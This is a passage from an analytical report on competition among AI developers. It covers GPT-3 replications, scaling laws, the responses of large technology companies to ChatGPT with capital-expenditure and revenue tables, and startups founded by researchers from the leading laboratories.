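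DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but didn't announce it for another year. Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, and Cottier counted it as the first successful replication of GPT-3 and the first equally good model with open weights. Until then, developers had mostly reached that level through their own incremental research, building models a little different from GPT-3.

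Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. He estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries, with a 90% confidence interval from 64% to 98%. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped most, followed by sponsors who paid for computing, and then free software for training large models. His best guess was that GPT-3's release had sped up work on large language models at both DeepMind and Google.

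These rankings are one researcher's judgements from nine cases, so they are fairly uncertain. But they suggest that seeing GPT-3 work did more to draw developers in than the formulas did. The two influences are hard to separate, because the GPT-3 paper contained both a demonstration and a graph showing that the trend had continued.

### Who entered before ChatGPT

The table shows four large models that followed GPT-3, with the sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed. The 6 × *N* × *D* rule gives the compute, and the re-estimated formula gives the predicted loss.

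| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.01 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
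| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 |

Google trained LaMDA and then PaLM, and Meta trained OPT-175B. Baidu in China and Naver in South Korea also built large models, and an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM.

So the published scaling results drew in developers before ChatGPT had shown there was a mass market, even though part of the recipe was wrong. Microsoft and Nvidia used nearly 50% more computing than DeepMind used for Chinchilla, but the formula predicts that their model would be slightly worse, because they used the extra computing to make it larger.

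However, most of these developers already had large AI laboratories and plenty of chips. A training run like GPT-3's cost a few million dollars, a small sum for Google or Microsoft, so their decision to fund one is weak evidence that they would have gone on to spend billions without a product that sold. BLOOM's developers were not trying to build a lasting business. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, is better evidence that the published results could attract private money. So is Anthropic, founded in 2021, although several of its founders had helped write the two OpenAI papers and knew far more than the papers contained.

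Later entrants used the scaling laws directly. DeepSeek's first language-model paper, from January 2024, applied the published method in its own scaling experiments. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the paper confirmed that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, but found that the best ratio depended on data quality, with better text calling for fewer tokens per parameter. DeepSeek could not have learned this from the published constants alone.

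Other developers deliberately departed from the 20-to-1 rule. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Meta did this in 2023 with the smallest of its first Llama models, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, or more than 140 per parameter.

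### What the laboratories stopped publishing

Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's number of layers, learning rate, batch size, data mixture and total compute. Less than three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

Outsiders used the published scaling laws to estimate undisclosed details of GPT-4. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) gave one estimate of about 28 trillion training tokens, which looked implausible given how much text earlier developers had collected. A second estimate, which assumed a different type of network, was 2 trillion tokens and about 1.1 trillion parameters. Both token figures were guesses, and the fourteenfold difference shows how little outsiders can learn from the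 laws about a model whose design is secret.

After that, the most detailed accounts tended to come from developers that released their weights. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the largest model's size (405 billion parameters), its training data (15.6 trillion tokens) and its compute (3.8 × 10^25 operations). When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed that more reinforcement learning improved results but didn't explain its method. DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

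*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that pretraining gives no lasting advantage because the important techniques are in public technical reports and open-weight models have caught up with the frontier. It is plausible that the important pretraining techniques are public, but the claim that open-weight models have caught up looks too strong, given how far they trailed on the Intelligence Index in October 2026.

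In late 2026, a new entrant can still learn most of how to build a good base model from public sources. It can look up the scaling formulas, their corrected constants and several detailed accounts of large training runs, and it can download other developers' models to compare with its own. Learning how to get from a good base model to the frontier is much harder, because that depends heavily on post-training. Leading developers publish little about post-training, and no public formula for it is as well tested as those for pretraining. An entrant's board could estimate the cost of a larger base model, but it would have much less information for deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning or predicting how much that spending would improve the model.

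## How ChatGPT's success changed the plans of the largest technology companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. By then Google, Microsoft and Meta had all trained language models at least as large as GPT-3. But they had little evidence that the public wanted to talk to one, and they were spending far less on AI than they would in 2026.

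### Users came first and revenue followed

A year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users. By autumn 2026 there were 1.2 billion, according to Mint, and almost 100 million of them had a paid subscription.

| Year | ChatGPT weekly users | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million in November (company-stated) | about $2 billion annualised at year-end (company-stated) | $41 million (audited) |
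| 2024 | 300 million in December (company-stated) | $3.7 billion (audited, leaked) | $386 million (audited) |
| 2025 | 800 million in October (company-stated) | $13.07 billion (audited, leaked) | $4.59 billion (audited) |
| 2026 | 1.2 billion in September (press reports) | $10 billion in the third quarter (company-stated) | $33.24 billion in nine months (company filing) |

These figures are not equally reliable. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its 2024 and 2025 figures come from leaked audited documents that Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He says the Financial Times verified the documents. Anthropic's annual figures come from its IPO prospectus, which Financial Express summarizes in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. American rules require the annual accounts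 in a prospectus to be audited, but not the interim quarterly ones.

The news site The Information reported OpenAI's $10 billion quarter, and Bloomberg followed with a story based on an unnamed source, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also gave the figure in an interview, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). OpenAI told investors that about 100 million paying customers made up 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies a total of just under 1.2 billion, roughly consistent with the figure of 1.2 billion users.

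Annualised revenue, or run-rate, needs more caution. It scales revenue from a recent period, often a month, up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run-rate is much higher than its revenue for the year. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 as $9 billion, about twice its revenue for that year. Run-rates also depend on accounting choices. According to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI became $50 billion in November 2026, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

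Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026, mostly because of its coding tools. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves out the share its partners keep.

The largest technology companies made their first decisions about ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 in response to its number of users, since it had almost no revenue. OpenAI had been telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023, less than Google earned in a day. Evidence that users would pay came later, and evidence of profit came later still and is incomplete. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss in the third.

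### Google

Google's reaction is the clearest case of ChatGPT changing a company's plans. In December 2022 its management declared a "code red", and chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams from other work to AI products. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it widely. In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

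Two months later, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The laboratories had been working on separate large models, with Brain researchers leading the work on PaLM and DeepMind training Gopher and Chinchilla, and both needed the same scarce chips. The merger replaced these separate efforts with one much more serious project, which released the first Gemini models in December 2023.

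Gemini took about two more years to become a threat to OpenAI. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its chatbot had 650 million monthly users and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, according to Mint. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red.

Google also invested in a competitor, Anthropic. It put in about $300 million around the time of ChatGPT's release and agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more.

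### Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. ChatGPT's success was not the only reason for the second investment, because the two companies were already discussing new funding in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But it probably led Microsoft to put OpenAI's technology into products faster. By early February 2023, an OpenAI model was answering questions in Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

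For the next two years, Microsoft mostly built and released small language models of its own. It had less need for a large one while it could sell OpenAI's, and its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI independently. In August 2025 it released a preview of MAI-1, a large model it had trained in-house on about 15,000 Nvidia chips. The model first ranked 13th on LMArena, a public website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

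OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and freed it to pursue AGI on its own. Within weeks, Microsoft had set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, in an effort to become a frontier developer itself. It had also joined Nvidia in pledging a combined $15 billion to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals.

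### Meta

Meta was already training its first LLaMA models when ChatGPT became popular, but ChatGPT's success changed the project's role within the company. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new product group to work on generative AI across the company. The weights leaked online within about a week of the release. Meta then made openness its strategy, and from July 2023 it let most businesses use Llama 2 for free.

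That approach worked well until the disappointing release of Llama 4 in April 2025. In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with unusually large pay packages.

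The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to Axios. Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*.

### Amazon

Amazon initially responded as a seller of computing. In April 2023 it announced Bedrock, a service that lets customers use models from several developers, including Amazon's own Titan models. In September it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it added another $4 billion in November 2024. According to InterCapital, it committed a further $25 billion in April 2026, with $5 billion upfront. By then Amazon had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

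Amazon's main in-house effort is the Nova family, introduced in December 2024. Amazon promoted the first Nova models largely on price, claiming that they cost at least 75% less than the best models of similar ability on Bedrock. Selling low-priced models makes sense for a cloud company, but it doesn't show that Amazon is trying to have the best one. Amazon meets the definition of a serious project mainly because it has the money and trains its own models. Its releases are less clear evidence that it intends to reach the frontier.

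### Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that other developers use, so ChatGPT's success brought it customers. It has used some of the proceeds to finance those customers. In September 2025 it said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but the following February it agreed to invest $30 billion. It also joined the November 2025 deal with Anthropic, and a year later it bought shares in the private placement that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing.

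Nvidia also develops models. It worked with Microsoft on the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG in 2021 and now releases open-weight models called Nemotron, often with their training data and methods. Giving models away can make commercial sense for Nvidia because people who download and adapt them need chips to run them. Since it sells chips, Nvidia has little to gain from beating its own customers to the frontier, and its models are better understood as help for entrants than as an attempt to take the lead.

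### Building a model and financing someone else's

These companies could build their own model or finance another company's. Building adds a rival directly if the company is new to the field, or turns a research group into a serious project if it isn't. Google and Meta mostly took this route. Financing adds a rival if the money keeps an independent developer going that could not otherwise have paid for its next model. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million and its operating loss was $551 million, so it needed outside money to survive. (A company can also just buy access to another developer's model, as Apple chose to do, which adds a customer but no rival.)

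Investing in another lab can also slow a company's work on its own models. Microsoft's investment helped keep OpenAI at the frontier, but the accompanying contract held back Microsoft's own work until late 2025. Amazon might have pushed Nova harder if it had not been able to sell Claude. Financing therefore probably removed some potential rivals for a while as well as adding others, so not every investment counts as one more competitor.

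That effect weakened once the investors began funding rival companies. By early 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon were also building models themselves. Investing in both companies makes sense for an investor that is unsure which will succeed.

Suppliers have a further reason to finance AI developers, because they benefit when their customers compete. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Big Technology, argued that two or three dominant laboratories with very high profit margins would be bad for every other part of the AI business, including chips, power and cloud computing. A developer far ahead of its rivals could bargain hard over chip prices, but it would be in a much weaker position as one of six bidding for the same chips. Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit from this competition whether or not they planned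 it. The financing is also easier to justify because some of the money comes straight back to the suppliers as purchases.

Financing AI developers has also been extremely profitable. At the price of Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These returns help explain why later investments were so much larger, but they don't explain the first ones, because nobody could have known in 2023 how much the stakes would be worth.

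### What the companies were defending

Google had the most to lose because it earns most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and someone who asks ChatGPT which dishwasher to buy may never see them. Google's management has admitted that its own AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links do, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Moving users to these products may therefore reduce Google's profit in the short term, but Google is better off losing search users to Gemini than to OpenAI if they are going to leave anyway.

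Google was protecting itself more against what ChatGPT might become than against any losses it had already suffered. The direct threat to its advertising revenue is still small. OpenAI began selling advertisements in February 2026, and its annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion by August. Alphabet's total revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion.

Microsoft and Amazon were mainly defending and expanding their cloud businesses. A frontier developer is a very large cloud customer, and its models attract other customers. According to Zitron's documents, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 were $17.2 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest in the company since 2019. Microsoft has to pay for chips and electricity out of those sales, but an investment that brings in so much business is attractive even if the shares turn out to be worth little.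 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers who spend on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary computing and storage.

Meta has no comparable cloud business. Zuckerberg argued that it should build its own AI partly to improve its social networks and advertising, and partly to avoid depending on a competitor. Meta reaches most of its users through phones, where Apple and Google set the rules, and he had complained for years that this hurt the company. Meta released the Llama weights partly to avoid the same dependence in AI, since developers who built on Llama would not be tied to OpenAI or Google.

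These companies also had a head start on equipment. Google had been designing its own AI chips since before 2015 and trained Gemini 3 on them, which may give it a large cost advantage over developers that buy from Nvidia. Meta had bought large numbers of processors to choose which videos to show people. A company that already owns data centres can use some of its machines for a training run and later use them to serve customers, so trying to build a frontier model is less risky for it than for a newcomer that has to rent everything.

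A company could have had any of these motives without believing in AGI. Even if it thought language models would never do more than improve search, it could still have spent billions to keep a competitor from dominating that market.

### Capital expenditure from 2022 to 2026

Capital expenditure shows when the companies started acting on a much larger scale. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those up to September 2026 cover cash spending on property and equipment in the companies' cash-flow statements. The nine-month figures come from the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and the forecasts from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

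| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sept 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 176 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 35 | 56 | 83 | 106 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 27 | 37 | 70 | 83 | 135–145 |
| Total | 151 | 147 | 228 | 376 | 497 | 720–740 |

Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding, and the forecasts for Microsoft and Meta include some leases. Counts that cover different sets of companies follow the same pattern. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, for example, shows that spending fell slightly from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $416 billion in 2025.

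The four companies' combined capital spending fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Amazon was cutting back after building too many warehouses during the pandemic, and even spending on its cloud business, AWS, declined for the first time that year, according to Platformonomics (2025). Microsoft, which had the closest relationship with OpenAI, was the only one of the four to increase its spending by much in 2023. The large increase across all four began in 2024.

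The delay makes it harder to attribute the spending to ChatGPT's launch alone. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, and chips were scarce in 2023, so there would have been some delay even if every board had decided to spend in January 2023. But by 2024 the companies had also seen ChatGPT keep growing, businesses pay for it, and GPT-4 show that a bigger training run still produced a much better model.

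In the first nine months of 2026, the companies' capital expenditure was $497 billion, almost all of the $498 billion their operations generated. In the same period of 2025, they spent $257 billion of $402 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Some investors doubt that the spending can continue. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

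### How much of it is for training

None of the four companies divides its capital expenditure between training models and serving customers, so very little of this spending can be confidently tied to training. They do disclose what they buy. Alphabet said that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on AWS in that quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to its shops and deliveries.

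Even a company that wanted to report the split between uses would have trouble doing so when it bought the chips. The same chip can train a model in March and answer customers' questions in April, and many of the machines run ordinary business software or rank posts and advertisements. A developer may also use chips to generate training data, which looks like serving a customer but is part of building a model.

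OpenAI's leaked accounts come closest to showing what share of spending goes on developing models. In 2025 the company's expenses to Microsoft included $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. Zitron believes the research and development figure most likely refers to training. If so, and if cost of revenue is mainly the cost of serving paying customers, about 62% of the $17.2 billion total went on developing models. That share covers experiments as well as final training runs and comes from only one company, so applying it to the whole table would be a mistake.

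The $10.59 billion equals about 13% of Microsoft's capital expenditure that year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI was renting, and rent covers electricity and staff as well as a share of equipment that lasts several years. Still, most of what Microsoft built in 2025 was probably not for training OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI was its most important AI customer.

Anthropic's prospectus is less helpful here. The company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, but Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, points out that this figure combines the cost of serving customers with other spending.

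### Where money did not buy a place at the front

Meta spent $37 billion on property and equipment in 2024 and released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. A chat-tuned version of one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on LMArena. It soon emerged that Meta had submitted an experimental version, and the version people could download ranked around 32nd. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, but postponed and never released it.

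Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report published in Business Standard as *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so it was only about $2.4 billion in 2024. Its models were nonetheless among the best available, especially for programming. Most of Meta's money went to other things, including its social networks, so it did not outspend Anthropic fifteen to one on language models. But Meta could easily have afforded everything Anthropic bought, so a lack of chips was probably not what held it back in early 2025.

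Google had a milder version of the problem. In July 2026 it delayed its latest Gemini model because of performance issues, according to a Bloomberg headline listed by Big Technology. It later shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in October. Google had these setbacks even though it had more experience than almost anyone, its own chips and about $50 billion of capital expenditure per quarter. It lost months but kept its position, as its next generation, Gemini 4, briefly took first place on the Intelligence Index in November.

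Amazon's difficulties lasted longer. It had sold the voice assistant Alexa since 2014 and had a very large team working on it. But when Amazon rebuilt Alexa around a modern language model, its own models performed poorly, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that the new version would rely mainly on Claude. Microsoft's late start is harder to interpret because its contract with OpenAI held it back. MAI-1's 13th place could reflect limited ability, a deliberately modest first attempt, or both.

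These cases are consistent with a gap in the published papers, which covered pretraining but not how to turn a pretrained model into one that customers preferred. Meta's recovery took about ten months, from the reorganisation to Muse Spark, and began with hiring people from rivals who knew how to do this. Muse was still expensive to run. In October 2026, Meta told investors that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient over the following year, and that it would be profitable once revenue had grown.

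## Startups founded by researchers who left the leading laboratories

Meta recovered by hiring people who already knew how to train a frontier model. Many people with that knowledge have started their own companies, and the press calls the recent ones neolabs. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded in two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion.

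Their record helps show how much entrants owed to experienced staff and how much to published papers.

### What a departing team takes with it

Researchers who have trained a large model remember the failed runs that papers usually leave out, and they can often tell early on whether a strange-looking loss curve will recover. Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, which records at least 35 manual restarts in about two months because of hardware failures. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and trained more cautiously. Few developers publish such logs, so newcomers have to learn much of this from their own mistakes. A team that already knows how to avoid those mistakes could save months.

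Several of Anthropic's founders had helped write OpenAI's scaling papers. The founders of Mistral, a French startup, also had closely related experience. Arthur Mensch had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on LLaMA at Meta. They founded Mistral in April 2023 and released a good model with 7 billion parameters that September.

Departing staff can legally take what they have learned, but not their employer's code, data or model weights. California makes most non-compete agreements void, so an engineer there can usually leave one developer and immediately join or found a competitor. The line between experience and trade secrets is less clear. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees stole trade secrets, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. That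 case concerns consumer devices, but an AI developer could bring a similar one.

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, started Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other Google veterans, and the team has had to rebuild its tools. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that they began by writing their own version-control system, distributed file system, job scheduler and collaborative programming tool. Dean and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat had designed much of Google's computing infrastructure, so they presumably knew what they wanted from these tools.

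Founders' reputations also matter because investors can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Five months later it had raised about $2 billion without any revenue or products, and nearly two-thirds of its team had come from OpenAI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025). Discovery Loop used its founders' former colleagues as a selling point. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter, a slide in its pitch deck lists founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and others who had worked in Dean's teams at Google.

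It is hard to tell from comparing startups how much difference the unpublished knowledge makes, because the teams with the most of it also tend to get the most money.

### What it still has to buy

Thinking Machines has disclosed enough about its first model, Inkling, for a rough estimate of the cost. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* gives its size as 975 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time. This design, a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The compute rule should therefore use the active parameters. With 45 trillion training tokens, it gives

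6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about 35 times as much computation as GPT-3 used, but less than a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If a chip managed 1,000 trillion operations a second in practice and rented for $5 an hour, the run would take about 3 million chip-hours and cost $15 million. Both assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, but the cost would still be a small part of $2 billion. The rest has to pay for staff, experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

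The company also needed post-training data. Although many of its staff had come from OpenAI, it generated some of its early data with other developers' open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot AI. It said that its next model would use only its own.

### Seven companies compared

The table covers five well-known startups and two newer ones. A company's first large funding round is its first of at least $100 million, and its first model is the first one it released.

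| Company | Where the founders came from | Founded | First large round | First model | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | $124 million, May 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | First on the Intelligence Index |
| xAI | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | March 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Part of SpaceX, still developing Grok |
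| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | April 2023 | €105 million, June 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Independent, behind the leaders |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Mainly OpenAI | June 2024 | $1 billion, September 2024 | None reported | No product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | February 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Well behind the leaders |
| AMI Labs | Mainly Meta | Around the end of 2025 | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | None reported | Early research |
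| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | None reported | Sharing early results with a few companies |

Asianet Newsable's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round* dates Anthropic to 2020, when its founders left OpenAI, a difference of only a month or two. xAI had raised about $135 million by December 2023 in several smaller investments.

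Anthropic is the only one of the seven that existed before ChatGPT. It and Mistral each started with a little over $100 million, while the four companies founded since 2024 each raised at least $1 billion in their first large round. These four raised that money before releasing a model, whereas xAI had already released one when it raised $6 billion. The larger rounds fit the idea that commercial success drew money into the field, because investors were paying far more for much the same thing, a respected team with a plan. But some of the increase reflects the higher cost of training, and the later founders were also more famous.

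### How long it took to catch up

One fairly strict test of whether a company has caught up with the leading laboratories is whether its model has taken first place in LMArena's user votes. Anthropic did so in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, a little over three years after its founding. xAI did so in February 2025 with Grok 3, 23 months after its founding.

Reaching second place is an easier test than reaching first. The first Claude ranked behind only GPT-4 when LMArena added it in May 2023, a little over two years after Anthropic's founding. xAI's Grok-2 tied for second 17 months after the company's founding. Mistral is a borderline case. Ten months after its founding, it claimed that Mistral Large was second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model directly. But LMArena voters ranked it lower, and Anthropic released Claude 3 a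 week after Mistral made the claim.

The successful teams needed roughly one and a half to three years. Anthropic could have been faster, since it finished training a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it until March 2023. xAI started later, when more of the methods were public, and Elon Musk's wealth and contacts helped it get far more chips than Anthropic could have afforded in 2021. xAI's shorter delay therefore doesn't show that its staff knew more.

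Two of the seven companies have passed the strict test. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, whose founders had also left large AI laboratories, had not passed it when larger companies hired those founders away. If these three are included, two of ten companies have passed. The success rate among all such startups is almost certainly lower, because these ten are some of the most famous and best funded.

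Some of the other eight may still succeed. Thinking Machines was 17 months old when it released Inkling, the same age as xAI at the release of Grok-2, but the company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Its next release, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the company announced an Intelligence Index score of 31, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. That is higher than the score of 20 mentioned earlier, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the index. Both scores are far below the leaders' 60 or more. A larger Inkling 2 might do considerably better, but the leaders will also have improved by then.

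Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build safe superintelligence without releasing a series of products along the way. In August 2026, investors and commentators hinted that a first model was close. According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of SSI, said he had tried what would be the most important model of the year, but he didn't name the developer. SSI had not been reported to have released anything by early December, 30 months after its founding. Neither the lack of a reported release, which fits SSI's plan to work quietly, nor praise from an investor is strong evidence of whether the company is succeeding.

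### Companies that scale the known recipe and companies that don't

Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines all rely on large-scale pretraining and post-training. Thinking Machines attributes the gains in Inkling 2 Small to more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run. These companies follow the published approach, but they had to work out many of the details themselves.

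The founder of AMI Labs, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He instead wants to build world models, which learn how physical surroundings behave and can predict what will happen next. They could be useful for robots and self-driving cars.

He is starting from a method called joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). During training, one part of the system turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and another turns the hidden part into a second list. The model learns to predict the second list from the first. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move.

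The results so far are modest. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model for images and text with 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it was about as good at visual understanding as the best comparable models with 2 billion parameters and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That could be a useful saving, but it is little evidence of what would happen at a hundred times the size. The published scaling laws can't be used to predict this because they cover only language models.

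Investors nevertheless gave AMI Labs almost twice the €500 million it had sought. They had no well-tested formula for predicting what the money would buy, so the scaling results can't explain this investment as they might explain one in Thinking Machines. The founders' reputations and the enthusiasm for AI after ChatGPT are better explanations. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, told investors not to expect quick revenue, because the company is starting with fundamental research, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also works on world models and has raised $1 billion.

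SSI probably belongs with the companies trying another method, although it has published almost nothing. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thinks the field is returning to research because models still generalise much worse than people do. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him saying that SSI studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. But SSI also wants much more computing power, so a new method may need scaling too. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that when Nvidia invested in July 2026, SSI said it would have ten times as much computing power within a year.

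Discovery Loop could end up in either group. It wants AI agents to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, evaluate the result and use what they learn to choose the next experiment. It is starting with its own machine learning research. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company had run more than 5,000 of these loops by December 2026 to improve its models and infrastructure. If the loops mostly find better settings for ordinary language models, Discovery Loop will be scaling the known recipe with fewer people, but if they find a new kind of model, it will be taking another path. Dean says that each of its 43 staff is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but he has published no data that would let anyone check this.

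### Founders who leave again

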